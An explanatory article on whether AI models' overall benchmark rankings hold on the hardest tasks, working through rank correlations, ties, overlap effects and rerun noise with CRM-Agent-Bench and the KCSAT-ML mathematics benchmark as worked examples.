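# Rank stability across difficulty tiers: when a model's overall benchmark rank does not hold on the hardest tasks

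## How difficulty tiers and rankings are compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI models under the same conditions to compare them. Most benchmarks produce a single score per model and a leaderboard that lists the models from highest score to lowest. The tasks usually vary in difficulty, and the order of the models on the hardest tasks may differ from their order on the whole set. Rank stability across difficulty tiers is the degree to which the two orders agree. It matters to anyone who picks a model for difficult work from a leaderboard that mostly reflects easier work.

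### From single tasks to a ranking

A grader first scores each attempt at a task, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The benchmark's designers decide what counts as a pass. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives credit for one of its 555 customer-management tasks only if every check attached to it succeeds, so a system that sends the right reply but charges the customer twice gets no credit.

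The aggregate score is the model's mean over all the tasks. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, write it as

s̄(m) = (1/N) × Σ s(m, qᵢ)

where s(m, qᵢ) is the score of model m on question i and N is the number of questions. Sorting the roster (the set of models in the comparison) by this score gives the ranking. Sorting also throws away the distances. The top eight of the sixteen systems in CRM-Agent-Bench lie within 2.88 percentage points of each other, or 16 tasks out of 555, so the drop from first place to eighth is smaller than it sounds.

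A difficulty tier is a group of tasks that someone has judged or measured to be about equally hard, and the hard tier is the most difficult of these groups. Regrouping the sum above by tier shows that the aggregate is a weighted mean of the tier scores:

aggregate = (n_easy/N) × s_easy + (n_medium/N) × s_medium + (n_hard/N) × s_hard

Here n is the number of tasks in a tier and s the model's mean score on them. Nobody has to choose these weights. They follow from how many tasks of each kind the designers happened to collect. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks and two models:

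| | Easy (70 tasks) | Medium (20 tasks) | Hard (10 tasks) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 10% | 81.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 40% | 81.0% |

A's aggregate is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 81.5, and B's is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 81.0. A leads, although B solves four of the ten hard tasks and A solves one. A is only 5 points ahead on the easy tier, while B is 30 points ahead on the hard tier, but each easy-tier point counts seven times as much. With these scores, A stays ahead as long as the benchmark has more than six easy tasks for every hard one. If the three tiers counted equally, B would lead 66.7 to 58.3.

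Neither weighting is inherently correct. In *How Robust are Model Rankings*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) deliberately weighted test samples by difficulty, and the ranking of their ten models changed.

Researchers also choose how to set the boundaries between tiers. Sometimes task writers label each task easy, medium or hard, as in CRM-Agent-Bench. Tiers can also be based on human solving time. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, OpenAI had annotators estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists 196 tasks under 15 minutes as easy and 45 over an hour as hard. Other benchmarks use human error rates. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) takes them from a nationwide Korean university entrance exam, and its hard tier holds the 78 mathematics questions with error rates of 76% or more. *FinExam-10K* (2026) uses model pass rates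 instead, classing a finance question as hard if at most a third of a panel of 17 models answers it correctly, though such a tier partly reflects the panel's own weaknesses. Structural complexity can be measured without test-takers. *AIDABench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, counts the key steps an expert would take and classes tasks with 13 or more as hard, while *GENSTRAT* (2026) computes five measures of complexity for program-generated card games.

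### Spearman's ρ

The usual way to compare a tier's ranking with the aggregate ranking is the Spearman correlation, ρ. For each model, take the difference d between its two ranks. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0.

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the aggregate and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the hard tier. Four models move by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is Σd² = 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

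The ρ of 0.8 comes from two swaps, one between the top two models and one between the bottom two. Undoing either swap alone raises ρ to 0.9, because the formula uses the size of each move but not its position in the ranking. A change of leader therefore lowers ρ exactly as much as a swap between the two weakest models. In *Weighting by Tying*, Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023) point out that the standard rank correlations weight every position equally, and they propose a version that lets the user weight some positions more heavily.

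A rank correlation can also be middling when the top of the ranking barely changes. In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) ranked the pages of English Wikipedia by several measures of importance. Two of the measures gave nearly the same top 20, but Kendall's τ, a rank correlation similar to ρ, was only 0.75 between them because the millions of obscure pages further down were in a fairly noisy order. A middling coefficient alone therefore doesn't show whether the order changed at the top or only further down.

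Ties need some care, and hard tiers produce a lot of them, since models that solve few tasks out of few will often solve the same number. The convention is to give tied models the average of the places they occupy. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, list two coding agents with the same score of 76.80% at ranks 3 and 4; under the convention both would hold rank 3.5. The short formula is then no longer exact, and ρ has to come from its general definition, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks:

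ρ = cov(R, S) / (σ_R × σ_S)

Spearman's ρ is generally defined as cov(R, S) / (σ_R σ_S), where R and S are the models' overall and hard-tier ranks, cov is their covariance and σ_R and σ_S are their standard deviations. If only the overall leader of five models solves anything on the hard tier, the other four share rank 3.5 there. This definition then gives ρ = 0.71, while the short formula, which assumes no ties, gives 0.75. If no model solves anything on the hard tier, all five tie, so σ_S is zero and ρ is undefined.

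The published figures of *AIDABench* allow the same calculation for eleven real models. Its easy, medium and hard tiers contain 29.5%, 49.4% and 21.1% of the tasks. Weighting each model's tier scores by those shares gives aggregates from 70.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 43.4 for a small Qwen model. On the hard tier, the top three and bottom three models keep their aggregate ranks. The five in between change order, and Qwen3-235B moves the most, rising from eighth to sixth. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/1320 = 0.96.

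Some of that agreement is automatic, because the hard tier makes up a fifth of the aggregate. Comparing the easy tier with the hard tier avoids this overlap, because they share no tasks. Between these two tiers, ρ is 0.92, and Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on the easy tasks but second on the hard ones.

### What the other measures add

Kendall's τ looks at models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n models,

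τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

D is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. When ties occur, researchers mostly use τ_b, a variant that corrects the denominator for tied pairs.

τ is more useful than ρ for choosing between two models because it can be converted into a pairwise reversal rate, the share of model pairs whose order flips between the two rankings. This rate excludes pairs that tie in either ranking. When there are no ties, it equals (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that in one pair out of ten, the model ranked lower on the leaderboard ranks higher on the hard tier. In the AIDABench comparison of hard tier and aggregate, 3 of 55 pairs flip.

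Rank displacement is the number of places a single model moves. It is the only one of these measures about a particular model, which is what a person considering that model cares about. Top-k churn is about membership of the leading group:

churn = (k − number of models in both top-k sets) / k

It is 0 if the top k models are the same in both rankings, in any order, and 1 if the two top-k groups have no models in common. The table shows the measures for five possible hard-tier results for the five models above, always listing the models in order of aggregate rank.

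| Ranks on the hard tier | ρ | τ | Pairs reversed | Largest displacement | Top-1 churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4 of 10 | 4 | 1 |

Churn is the only measure that differs between the top two rows. The bottom two rows have the same τ because four pairs of models swap order in each, but ρ drops much further when one model falls from first to last because it squares each model's change in rank.

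When more systems are ranked, τ and ρ can both stay high even if one system falls sharply. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) ranked 16 document-reading systems on digital pages and again on scans of the same pages. The top system on digital pages fell to sixth on the scans, but only 10% of the pairs of systems changed order, so τ was 0.80, and ρ, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.93.

### Three different questions

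All of these measures show only whether the order changed in the data at hand, which is a matter of arithmetic once the tiers and the treatment of ties are fixed. The claims that the order would change again with fresh data and that the change reflects a different ability each need their own evidence.

Fresh data can mean new tasks of the same kind or just another run on the old ones. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated the tasks in each as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. In the first example, suppose B solves the one hard task that A solves and three more. If the models were equally good, each task that only one of them solves would be equally likely to go to either model, and B would get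 all three one time in eight. With only ten tasks, 40% against 10% is therefore weak evidence that B is better, even though the gap looks large.

Reruns add noise even when the tasks stay the same. Banerjee and colleagues ran their sixteen systems through the full benchmark three times, and ρ between one round and another ranged from 0.869 to 0.934. A ρ of 0.9 between a tier and the aggregate would be nothing remarkable there, as mere repetition gives about the same figure. (With only a handful of models, even quite high or low values of ρ can arise by chance.)

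*Benchmark^2* (2026) measures the reliability of a ranking with a stability score. It draws 100 random samples of tasks, ranks the models on each, and averages τ over all pairs of those rankings. It counts a score above 0.7 as high. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) instead estimates, for each pair of models, the probability that one is really better than the other given the results. This separates the estimated order of two models from the evidence that they differ.

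A random control shows whether a reordering is more than sampling noise. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on the half of a benchmark's questions that least favoured one model family over another at equal ability, then on random halves matched for topic and difficulty. The overall order barely changed on any of the five benchmarks (τ_b between 0.90 and 0.95), but pairs from different families that had started within one percentage point of each other were less stable. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, 47.1% of those pairs reversed under the chosen questions and 18.5% under random ones, a difference that chance does not explain. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, the figures were 33.8% and 34.7%, so all of the reversals there could be noise.

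Even a change in rank that survives such a control may not reflect a different ability. Zheng and Yang found no family with a consistent advantage across benchmarks, although the reversals in four of the five were clearly systematic. Hard tasks also tend to differ from easy ones in ways other than difficulty. They may be longer or require a stricter output format, and a model that has trouble with the format will drop in the hard tier for a reason unrelated to its reasoning. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require output formats that can be a challenge for models. They recommend testing such side skills on their own and measuring each component of a composite ability separately.

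Evidence for a hard tier's ranking would be more convincing if the ranking predicted results on new hard tasks, from outside the benchmark, better than the aggregate ranking does. *GENSTRAT* reports a similar result for a whole benchmark. Its ranking predicts how models do on kinds of games that are new to them, including a board game and a negotiation, better than a general-capability leaderboard does.

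## Customer-service agents: sixteen systems on easy, medium and hard tasks

The number of easy, medium and hard tasks that each system passed on CRM-Agent-Bench is public, and ρ can be calculated from those counts alone. Banerjee and colleagues at Salesforce, which makes customer relationship management (CRM) software, released the benchmark in October 2026. It tests agents, which are language models that can use software tools as well as write replies, on tasks such as refunds, bank transfers, travel bookings and support cases.

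In one task, a customer asks to move $1,000 out of an account that holds $180. The transfer tool rejects the amount, and the customer then says they meant $50. To pass, the agent must validate both amounts, carry out only the $50 transfer and leave the correct balance in each account. A second model, gpt-5-mini, plays the customer. It receives the agent's replies but not its tool calls, and it generates each message in response to the last reply, so conversations can vary. All sixteen models use the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls which ones it can use on each turn.

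The task writers labelled 199 tasks easy, 208 medium and 148 hard. The labels are hidden from the agents and the grader. They match difficulty to some extent, since no system has a higher pass rate on a harder tier than on an easier one. But the hard tier isn't very hard for good systems. The twelve best average 85.8% on easy tasks, 79.6% on medium ones and 76.3% on hard ones.

### Second place and ninth place

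Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each pass 451 of the 555 tasks and share fifth place. On the hard tier, Sonnet 5 comes second with 79.05% and Sol comes ninth with 74.32%. Banerjee and colleagues give this as their main example of systems changing order between tiers. Someone choosing an agent for difficult cases might well conclude that Sonnet 5 is the better choice.

The ranks make the difference look larger than it is. The second-place system solved 117 hard tasks and the ninth-place system solved 110. The six systems between them, some of them tied, solved 116, 114, 112 or 111, so a few tasks either way can move a system several places.

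Sonnet 5 and Sol have the same total, so if Sonnet 5 passes seven more hard tasks, it must pass seven fewer of the others. It passes 334 of the 407 easy and medium tasks, and Sol passes 341. Any two systems with equal totals will reverse like this in some direction unless they also tie on the hard tier. The reversal therefore isn't surprising in itself, and its importance depends on whether seven tasks is a large difference.

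### Calculating ρ

Banerjee and colleagues publish no correlation between results on any difficulty tier and overall results. We calculated the figures below from their published counts of passed tasks, giving tied systems the average of their ranks.

| System | All tasks (555) | Rank | Hard (148) | Rank | Easy and medium (407) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | 1 | 118 | 1 | 346 | 1 |
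| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | 2 | 116 | 3.5 | 343 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 455 | 3 | 114 | 5.5 | 341 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 453 | 4 | 116 | 3.5 | 337 | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 451 | 6 | 117 | 2 | 334 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 451 | 6 | 114 | 5.5 | 337 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 451 | 6 | 110 | 9 | 341 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 448 | 8 | 109 | 11 | 339 | 5 |
| Inkling Small | 442 | 9 | 109 | 11 | 333 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 439 | 10.5 | 109 | 11 | 330 | 10 |
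| GPT-5.4 Nano | 439 | 10.5 | 111 | 8 | 328 | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 437 | 12 | 112 | 7 | 325 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 422 | 13 | 98 | 13 | 324 | 13 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 364 | 14 | 90 | 14 | 274 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 357 | 15.5 | 74 | 15.5 | 283 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 357 | 15.5 | 74 | 15.5 | 283 | 14.5 |

Across all sixteen systems, the squared differences between hard-tier rank and aggregate rank add up to Σd² = 78.5. More than half of that comes from two systems. Sonnet 5's two ranks are 6 and 2, so its d² is 16, and Muse Glimmer's are 12 and 7, so its d² is 25.

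Because of the ties, the short formula for ρ isn't exact here. An equivalent of the general definition that still works from Σd² is

ρ = (A + B − Σd²) / (2√(AB))

where A and B measure how spread out each column of ranks is. Without ties, both equal (n³ − n)/12, which is 340 for sixteen systems. Each group of t tied systems takes away (t³ − t)/12, so a pair costs 0.5 and a three-way tie costs 2. The aggregate column has one three-way tie and two pairs, so A = 337. The hard column has one three-way tie and three pairs, so B = 336.5. Then

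ρ = (337 + 336.5 − 78.5) / (2√(337 × 336.5)) = 595/673.5 = 0.88

The same steps give three more values. One is calculated using only the easy and medium tasks instead of the aggregate. The other two come from repeating both comparisons with only the top twelve systems, re-ranked among themselves.

| Hard-tier ranking compared with | All sixteen systems | Top twelve |
|---|---|---|
| All 555 tasks | 0.88 (Σd² = 78.5) | 0.72 (Σd² = 78.5) |
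| The 407 easy and medium tasks | 0.76 (Σd² = 163.5) | 0.44 (Σd² = 157.5) |

So agreement between the same hard-tier results and "the rest of the benchmark" ranges from 0.44 to 0.88, depending on two choices unrelated to how the agents behave.

### Overlap between the part and the whole

The drop from 0.88 to 0.76 comes from removing the hard tasks from the score that the hard tier is compared with. The aggregate includes the hard tier, so a system that gets lucky on hard tasks rises in both rankings. Sonnet 5's 117 hard passes, for example, lift its aggregate rank to joint fifth, so its move to second on the hard tier looks modest. On the easy and medium tasks alone it ranks eighth, and its d² rises from 16 to 36.

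Designers of school and university tests have long faced the same problem when checking how well a question correlates with the rest of a test. They subtract the question's score from the total before correlating the two, because otherwise part of the correlation is the question's correlation with itself, as *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) explains for a physics test. A hard tier that makes up 27% of the tasks inflates the correlation far more than a single question would.

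How much agreement would the overlap produce by itself? Suppose the number of hard tasks a system passes had no relation at all to the number of other tasks it passes. The ordinary correlation between the hard count and the total would then be

s_hard / √(s_hard² + s_other²)

where each s is the standard deviation of the systems' counts. Over the sixteen systems these are 14.3 and 23.2 tasks, which gives 0.52. Over the top twelve they are 3.3 and 6.4, which gives 0.47. These are correlations of counts and not of ranks, but they are close enough to show the scale. A published ρ of 0.5 between a hard tier and its own aggregate could mean no relationship whatsoever, and 0.72 for the top twelve is a good deal less impressive next to 0.47 than next to zero.

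The aggregate comparison is still valid, even with the overlap. The 0.88 is the right figure for judging how well the published leaderboard can stand in for a hard-tier leaderboard, because the published leaderboard includes the hard tasks. The 0.76 is useful for finding out whether success on easier work goes with success on harder work.

### Leaving out the weak systems

In every row of the small table, ρ falls again when only the top twelve systems are counted, because of range restriction. The bottom four systems are the easiest to rank, so including them raises ρ. GPT-4.1 Nano passes 74 hard tasks and every system in the top twelve passes at least 109, so no reasonable amount of noise will reverse their order.

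In the comparison with the aggregate, the bottom four systems hold the same ranks in both orders, so Σd² is 78.5 with or without them. All of the disagreement is among the top twelve. Removing the bottom four only reduces A + B, the total against which the formula measures Σd², from 673.5 to 280.5, and ρ falls from 0.88 to 0.72 as a result.

The problem is worse for correlations on raw scores. Bowyer and colleagues note that such a correlation depends on the size of the scores, so some models affect it much more than others, and that using ranks avoids this. Here the raw-score correlation between passes on hard tasks and passes on the other tasks is 0.91 for all sixteen systems, mostly because of three very weak ones, and 0.46 for the top twelve.

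*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates model capability to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, found something similar. Three of the five benchmarks it could check question by question had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with its capability estimate. On another, where the models were all close in ability, the correlation between plain accuracy and estimated capability was 0.21. A benchmark that ranks models well across a wide range of ability can be nearly useless for ranking the closely matched models a buyer would shortlist.

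Where to set the cutoff is a judgement call. Twelve is a natural choice because the same twelve systems lead on the aggregate, the hard tier and the easier tasks, and because Claude Haiku 4.5, in thirteenth, is 11 hard tasks behind the nearest of them. With a cutoff at eight, which is the paper's "top group", the hard-tier ranking would have a correlation of 0.68 with the aggregate and 0.10 with the easier tasks. The 0.10 is partly a result of choosing systems by their totals. When totals are nearly equal, a system that is strong on one part has to be weak on the other, as with Sonnet 5 and Sol.

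The right column to use depends on the shortlist. The sixteen-system figure applies if the shortlist includes GPT-4.1 Nano. But most people choosing an agent for hard cases will be comparing systems in the top half of the table, and for them the aggregate is a much poorer guide than 0.88 suggests.

### What a second run does to the ranking

The three rounds that Banerjee and colleagues ran provide a baseline, which is needed before reading 0.72 or 0.44 as evidence that hard tasks call on a different ability. The tasks and the difficulty mix stayed the same, so any change of order between rounds came from chance in the agents, the simulated customer and the grading.

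The 0.88 between the hard tier and the aggregate falls inside the range of 0.869 to 0.934 already given for ρ between rounds.

The fair baseline for the top twelve systems is their own agreement between rounds, since range restriction lowers that too. Recalculated from the published round totals, this agreement is 0.82 between rounds 1 and 2, 0.69 between rounds 1 and 3, and 0.86 between rounds 2 and 3. Their agreement of 0.72 between the aggregate and the hard tier also falls within this range, so the leading systems change order about as much on the hard tier as they do when the same benchmark is rerun.

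(The two comparisons aren't perfectly matched. The hard tier and the aggregate come from the same run and share its luck, which raises their agreement. The hard tier also has far fewer tasks, which lowers it.)

Sonnet 5's rank fell with each rerun. It passed 451 tasks in the first round, 445 in the second and 441 in the third, moving from joint fifth to eighth to joint tenth. It is eighth on the mean of the three rounds. Sol passed 451, 457 and 451 and is sixth on the mean, so the two tied only in the first round, which was Sonnet 5's best. The tier table covers only that round. Some of Sonnet 5's 117 hard passes were probably luck, although the totals don't show whether its later losses were on hard tasks or easy ones.

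Agents working on code behave much the same way. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make whole applications run faster, gave eight agents three runs per task. Kendall's τ between two rounds was 0.79 to 0.86, and ρ calculated from the printed scores is 0.90 to 0.95. First, second and last place never changed, and all the swaps were among agents with similar scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words.

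All of these figures are for whole benchmarks, and results on a tier of 148 tasks will be noisier. In a separate experiment, Banerjee and colleagues had other models play the customer. With GPT-6 Luna in that role, 9.49% of Sonnet 5's task outcomes differed between rounds. At that rate, about 14 of the 148 hard outcomes would change on a rerun. If gains and losses were equally likely, the typical net change would be √14, or nearly 4 tasks. If Sonnet 5's score of 117 fell by 4 and every other system's score stayed the same, it would rank sixth on the hard tier.

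### New tasks would add more noise

Reruns keep the same 555 tasks. A buyer's own difficult cases will be different ones, and the task writers could just as well have come up with another 148. For a system that passes 76.3% of hard tasks, the standard error from this kind of sampling is

√(0.763 × 0.237 / 148) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The top twelve span 6.1 points from best to worst, and the standard deviation of their scores is 2.3 points. So their scores differ from one another by less than one would expect from twelve equally good systems that each received their own random set of 148 tasks.

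That comparison is a little too strict, because the systems all attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard set would lower every score but mostly preserve the order. The order depends on how often one system passes a task that another fails, which the paper reports for a few pairs for the whole benchmark.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the top two, are one such pair. Flash passes 50 tasks that Opus fails, and Opus passes 45 that Flash fails. McNemar's test, which uses only these 95 tasks, gives p = 0.682, so two equally good systems would differ by at least five tasks about two times in three. Flash also led in both later rounds, by 3.24 and 2.55 points, so it is probably better on these 555 tasks. But all three rounds used the same tasks, so they can't show that the lead would carry over to new ones. On the hard tier, the two pass 118 and 116 tasks.

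### A random hard tier

The value of 0.44 between the hard tier and the easier tasks is well below anything in the reruns. But the reruns repeat the same 555 tasks, while this comparison is between 148 tasks and 407 different ones, so it needs another baseline. A better control is to draw 148 of the 555 tasks at random, ignoring the difficulty labels, and compare the order of the systems on those tasks with their order on the other 407.

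For Sonnet 5 and Sol the published numbers are enough to do this. Each fails 104 tasks and they share 50 of those failures, so there are 54 tasks that only Sonnet 5 passes and 54 that only Sol passes. In a random draw of 148, the difference between their counts averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√(148 × (407/554) × (108/555)) = 4.6 tasks

About 16% of random "hard tiers" then separate these two systems by seven or more in either direction, at least as wide a gap as in the real hard tier. This is also the widest gap among three tied systems, and the chance that at least one of their three pairs would show a gap this wide is higher than 16%.

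The control can be extended to the top twelve with one assumption. Let V be the variance of the twelve totals, which is 71.2, and f the share of tasks in the draw, 148/555 = 0.267. On average a random draw contains a fraction f of each system's lead over the others. It also adds some luck, with variance e. Whatever luck puts into the 148 tasks is missing from the other 407, so e enters the covariance with a minus sign:

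- variance of the counts on the 148 tasks: f²V + e
- variance of the counts on the other 407: (1 − f)²V + e
- covariance between them: f(1 − f)V − e

The size of e depends on how many tasks a typical pair of systems disagrees on. The paper gives this for four pairs, directly or through shared failures: 78, 95, 108 and 108, or 97 on average. Assuming the other pairs are similar, e is about 9.5 (half of 148 × 407/554 × 97/555). The correlation to expect between a random 148 tasks and the remaining 407 is then roughly

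(13.9 − 9.5) / √(14.6 × 47.8) = 0.17

With 78 disagreements per pair it would be about 0.26, and with 108 about 0.12. The correlation of counts for the real hard tier is 0.46.

So the hard tier agrees with the easier tasks somewhat better than we would expect from a random group of the same size. That expectation is an average over draws, and with twelve systems individual draws would vary a lot, so the 0.46 isn't evidence of unusually good agreement either. But the comparison removes the reason to read anything into a ρ of 0.44. Almost any two groups of tasks from this benchmark would rank systems this close together quite differently.

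### What could settle the order

The counts do support a coarse ordering on hard tasks. The three weakest systems pass 90, 74 and 74 of them, at least 19 fewer than any of the top twelve. That gap is more than two standard errors, even without adjusting for the fact that the systems share the same tasks. These three are also at the bottom of the aggregate ranking, so that ranking places them correctly on hard tasks. Haiku 4.5 is probably weaker than the top twelve as well, but its gap of 11 tasks to the nearest of them is weaker evidence.

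The counts don't establish an order within the top twelve. They don't show that Sonnet 5 is better than Sol at hard tasks, or that Flash is better than Sonnet 5. They also don't show that the twelve are equally good. One attempt at each of 148 tasks could easily fail to reveal a real difference of 4 or 5 points between two of them, and a difference that size would matter to a company with thousands of difficult cases. Banerjee and colleagues call the comparisons in their single-run leaderboard descriptive and don't claim they are statistically significant.

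The most useful addition would be each system's pass or fail result on each hard task in all three rounds. The random control could then use actual draws instead of an assumed rate of disagreement. Sonnet 5's seven-task lead over Sol would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test only if their results differed on nine hard tasks or fewer. If their 108 disagreements are spread evenly over the benchmark, about 29 are on hard tasks. The later rounds would also show whether Sonnet 5 stayed ahead of Sol on hard tasks while it fell behind on the total. If it did, that would be much better evidence of a particular strength than a single second-place finish.

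More rounds would help, but slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which ran coding agents repeatedly on open-weight models, estimates that telling its agents apart on a given model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. More rounds also wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 148 tasks.

The per-task results should also include each task's business domain, since the hard tier may differ from the others in subject as well as difficulty. Muse Glimmer rises the most on the hard tier, from twelfth to seventh. It is also the best of the sixteen systems at customer support, where it completes 68% of tasks and every system falls below its own average. Among the top twelve, the hard-tier order correlates with the customer-support order at 0.64, compared with 0.44 for the easy and medium tasks. Some of that may again be overlap, if many hard tasks are customer-support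 tasks. In that case, Muse's rise could come from its skill at customer support and would matter little to a buyer with difficult payment cases.

Even a certain ranking would apply only to these models inside Salesforce's scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that they ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold with a reliability of at least 0.935 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the underlying models, reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097, because the remaining uncertainty came from testing too few scaffolds. A company that plans to run Sonnet 5 or Sol in its own software would learn more from testing both there, on its own hard cases, than from a more precise version of Salesforce's table.

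## A Korean university entrance exam: how far 78 hard questions fix the order

KCSAT-ML, a mathematics benchmark released in June 2026, bases difficulty on how people did on the same questions in an exam. Salesforce's task writers instead decided for themselves which customer-service tasks were hard.

Hundreds of thousands of people a year take the College Scholastic Ability Test, which decides university entrance in Korea. After each exam, the public broadcaster EBS's learning platform collects answers from a large share of them and publishes the error rate, the percentage who answered wrong, for questions worth 3 or 4 points. KCSAT-ML has 664 questions from the 2014 to 2025 exams, and the 339 with a published error rate form its core set.

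| Tier | Candidates who got it wrong | Questions | Short-answer in the exam | Models' accuracy, reasoning off | Models' accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 50% | 148 | 37 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Medium | 51–75% | 113 | 30 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| Hard | 76% or more | 78 | 69 | 25.3% | 58.6% |

The tiers differ in format as well as difficulty. In the exam, most easy and medium questions were multiple-choice with five options, so candidates could guess, while nearly all the hard ones required a written answer. Some questions are therefore in a lower tier partly because guessing helped the human candidates, but the models had to write an answer to every question.

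The human error rates also explain only part of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy, 27% with reasoning off and 18% with reasoning on. Other benchmarks show a similar or weaker link. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared several human measures of difficulty with estimates from models' answers, and on most datasets found little or no positive correlation. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. Human error rates still have the advantage that they don't depend on the models being ranked.

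### What the total score already decides

The designers tested 34 model families, most of them with several reasoning budgets, which limit how much text a model can generate to work through a problem before it answers. GPT-5 appears in the results five times, with scores from 7.7% when it had to answer at once to 94.1% at its highest setting. The ranking therefore compares configurations (a model plus a budget), whose scores range from 0% to 99.4%.

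Total scores range so widely that arithmetic alone determines much of the order on the hard tier. GPT-5.1 answering at once gets 30 of the 339 questions right, so it can get at most 30 of the 78 hard ones. At its highest setting it misses 23 questions, so it must get at least 55 of the hard ones. Any hard tier of 78 questions would therefore rank these two configurations in the same order as the total score.

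At their highest settings, GPT-5 misses 20 questions in total and GPT-5.1 misses 23. GPT-5 could have answered anywhere from 58 to 78 of the hard questions correctly, and GPT-5.1 anywhere from 55 to 78, so their totals don't determine which is ahead on the hard tier.

KCSAT-ML reports that models with similar totals can fail on different questions. For each tier, it calculates the share of questions on which a model has a higher error rate than the human candidates. Difficulty-aligned reasoning gain is the amount by which reasoning reduces that share on the hard tier, minus the reduction on the easy tier. The gain is +18.0 points for GPT-5.1 and −4.0 for GPT-5, so reasoning helped GPT-5.1 more on hard questions and GPT-5 slightly more on easy ones.

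The measure subtracts each model's own starting point, so it doesn't rank models on the hard tier. The designers measure that starting point at the lowest reasoning setting, where GPT-5 scores 82.9% and GPT-5.1 only 73.7%. Their other main example is even weaker. They describe Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as reaching comparable accuracy with very different gains, but the models' best scores in their results are 31.9% and 49.3%.

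### Repeated runs

To measure how much scores vary by chance, the designers ran 76 configurations five times each on the core set. The median standard deviation of a configuration's accuracy was 1.4 percentage points, and 83% of configurations were under 5 points. They note that this variation is small compared with the gaps between tiers (25 points or more) and, for most models, between reasoning off and on (30 points or more). But the gaps between neighbours in a ranking are much smaller than these.

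A standard deviation of 1.4 points is nearly 5 questions out of 339. If two configurations each vary this much, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of almost 7 questions, and GPT-5 leads GPT-5.1 by only 3. Configurations near 100% probably vary less, since they fail few questions. If the changes between runs are spread evenly across the questions, a configuration's score on the hard tier would have a standard deviation of a little over 2 questions out of 78, or 2.9 points.

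### Folds of seven or eight questions

For the second check, the designers split the hard tier into groups of questions, called folds, and correlated the models' accuracy on each fold with their accuracy on the whole tier. The average Pearson correlation r was 0.997 with two folds of 39 questions and 0.975 with ten folds of seven or eight. The designers conclude that the ranking on the hard tier doesn't depend on which questions are in it.

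It would be remarkable if eight questions could rank models almost as well as 78. One reason for doubt is that each fold is part of the tier it is compared with, but this turns out to matter little. If all k folds are equally variable and have the same correlation h with one another, then

r(fold, tier) = √((1 + (k − 1)h) / k)

Ten unrelated folds would give 0.32. A value of 0.975 implies h = 0.945, so even two folds with no questions in common would agree very closely.

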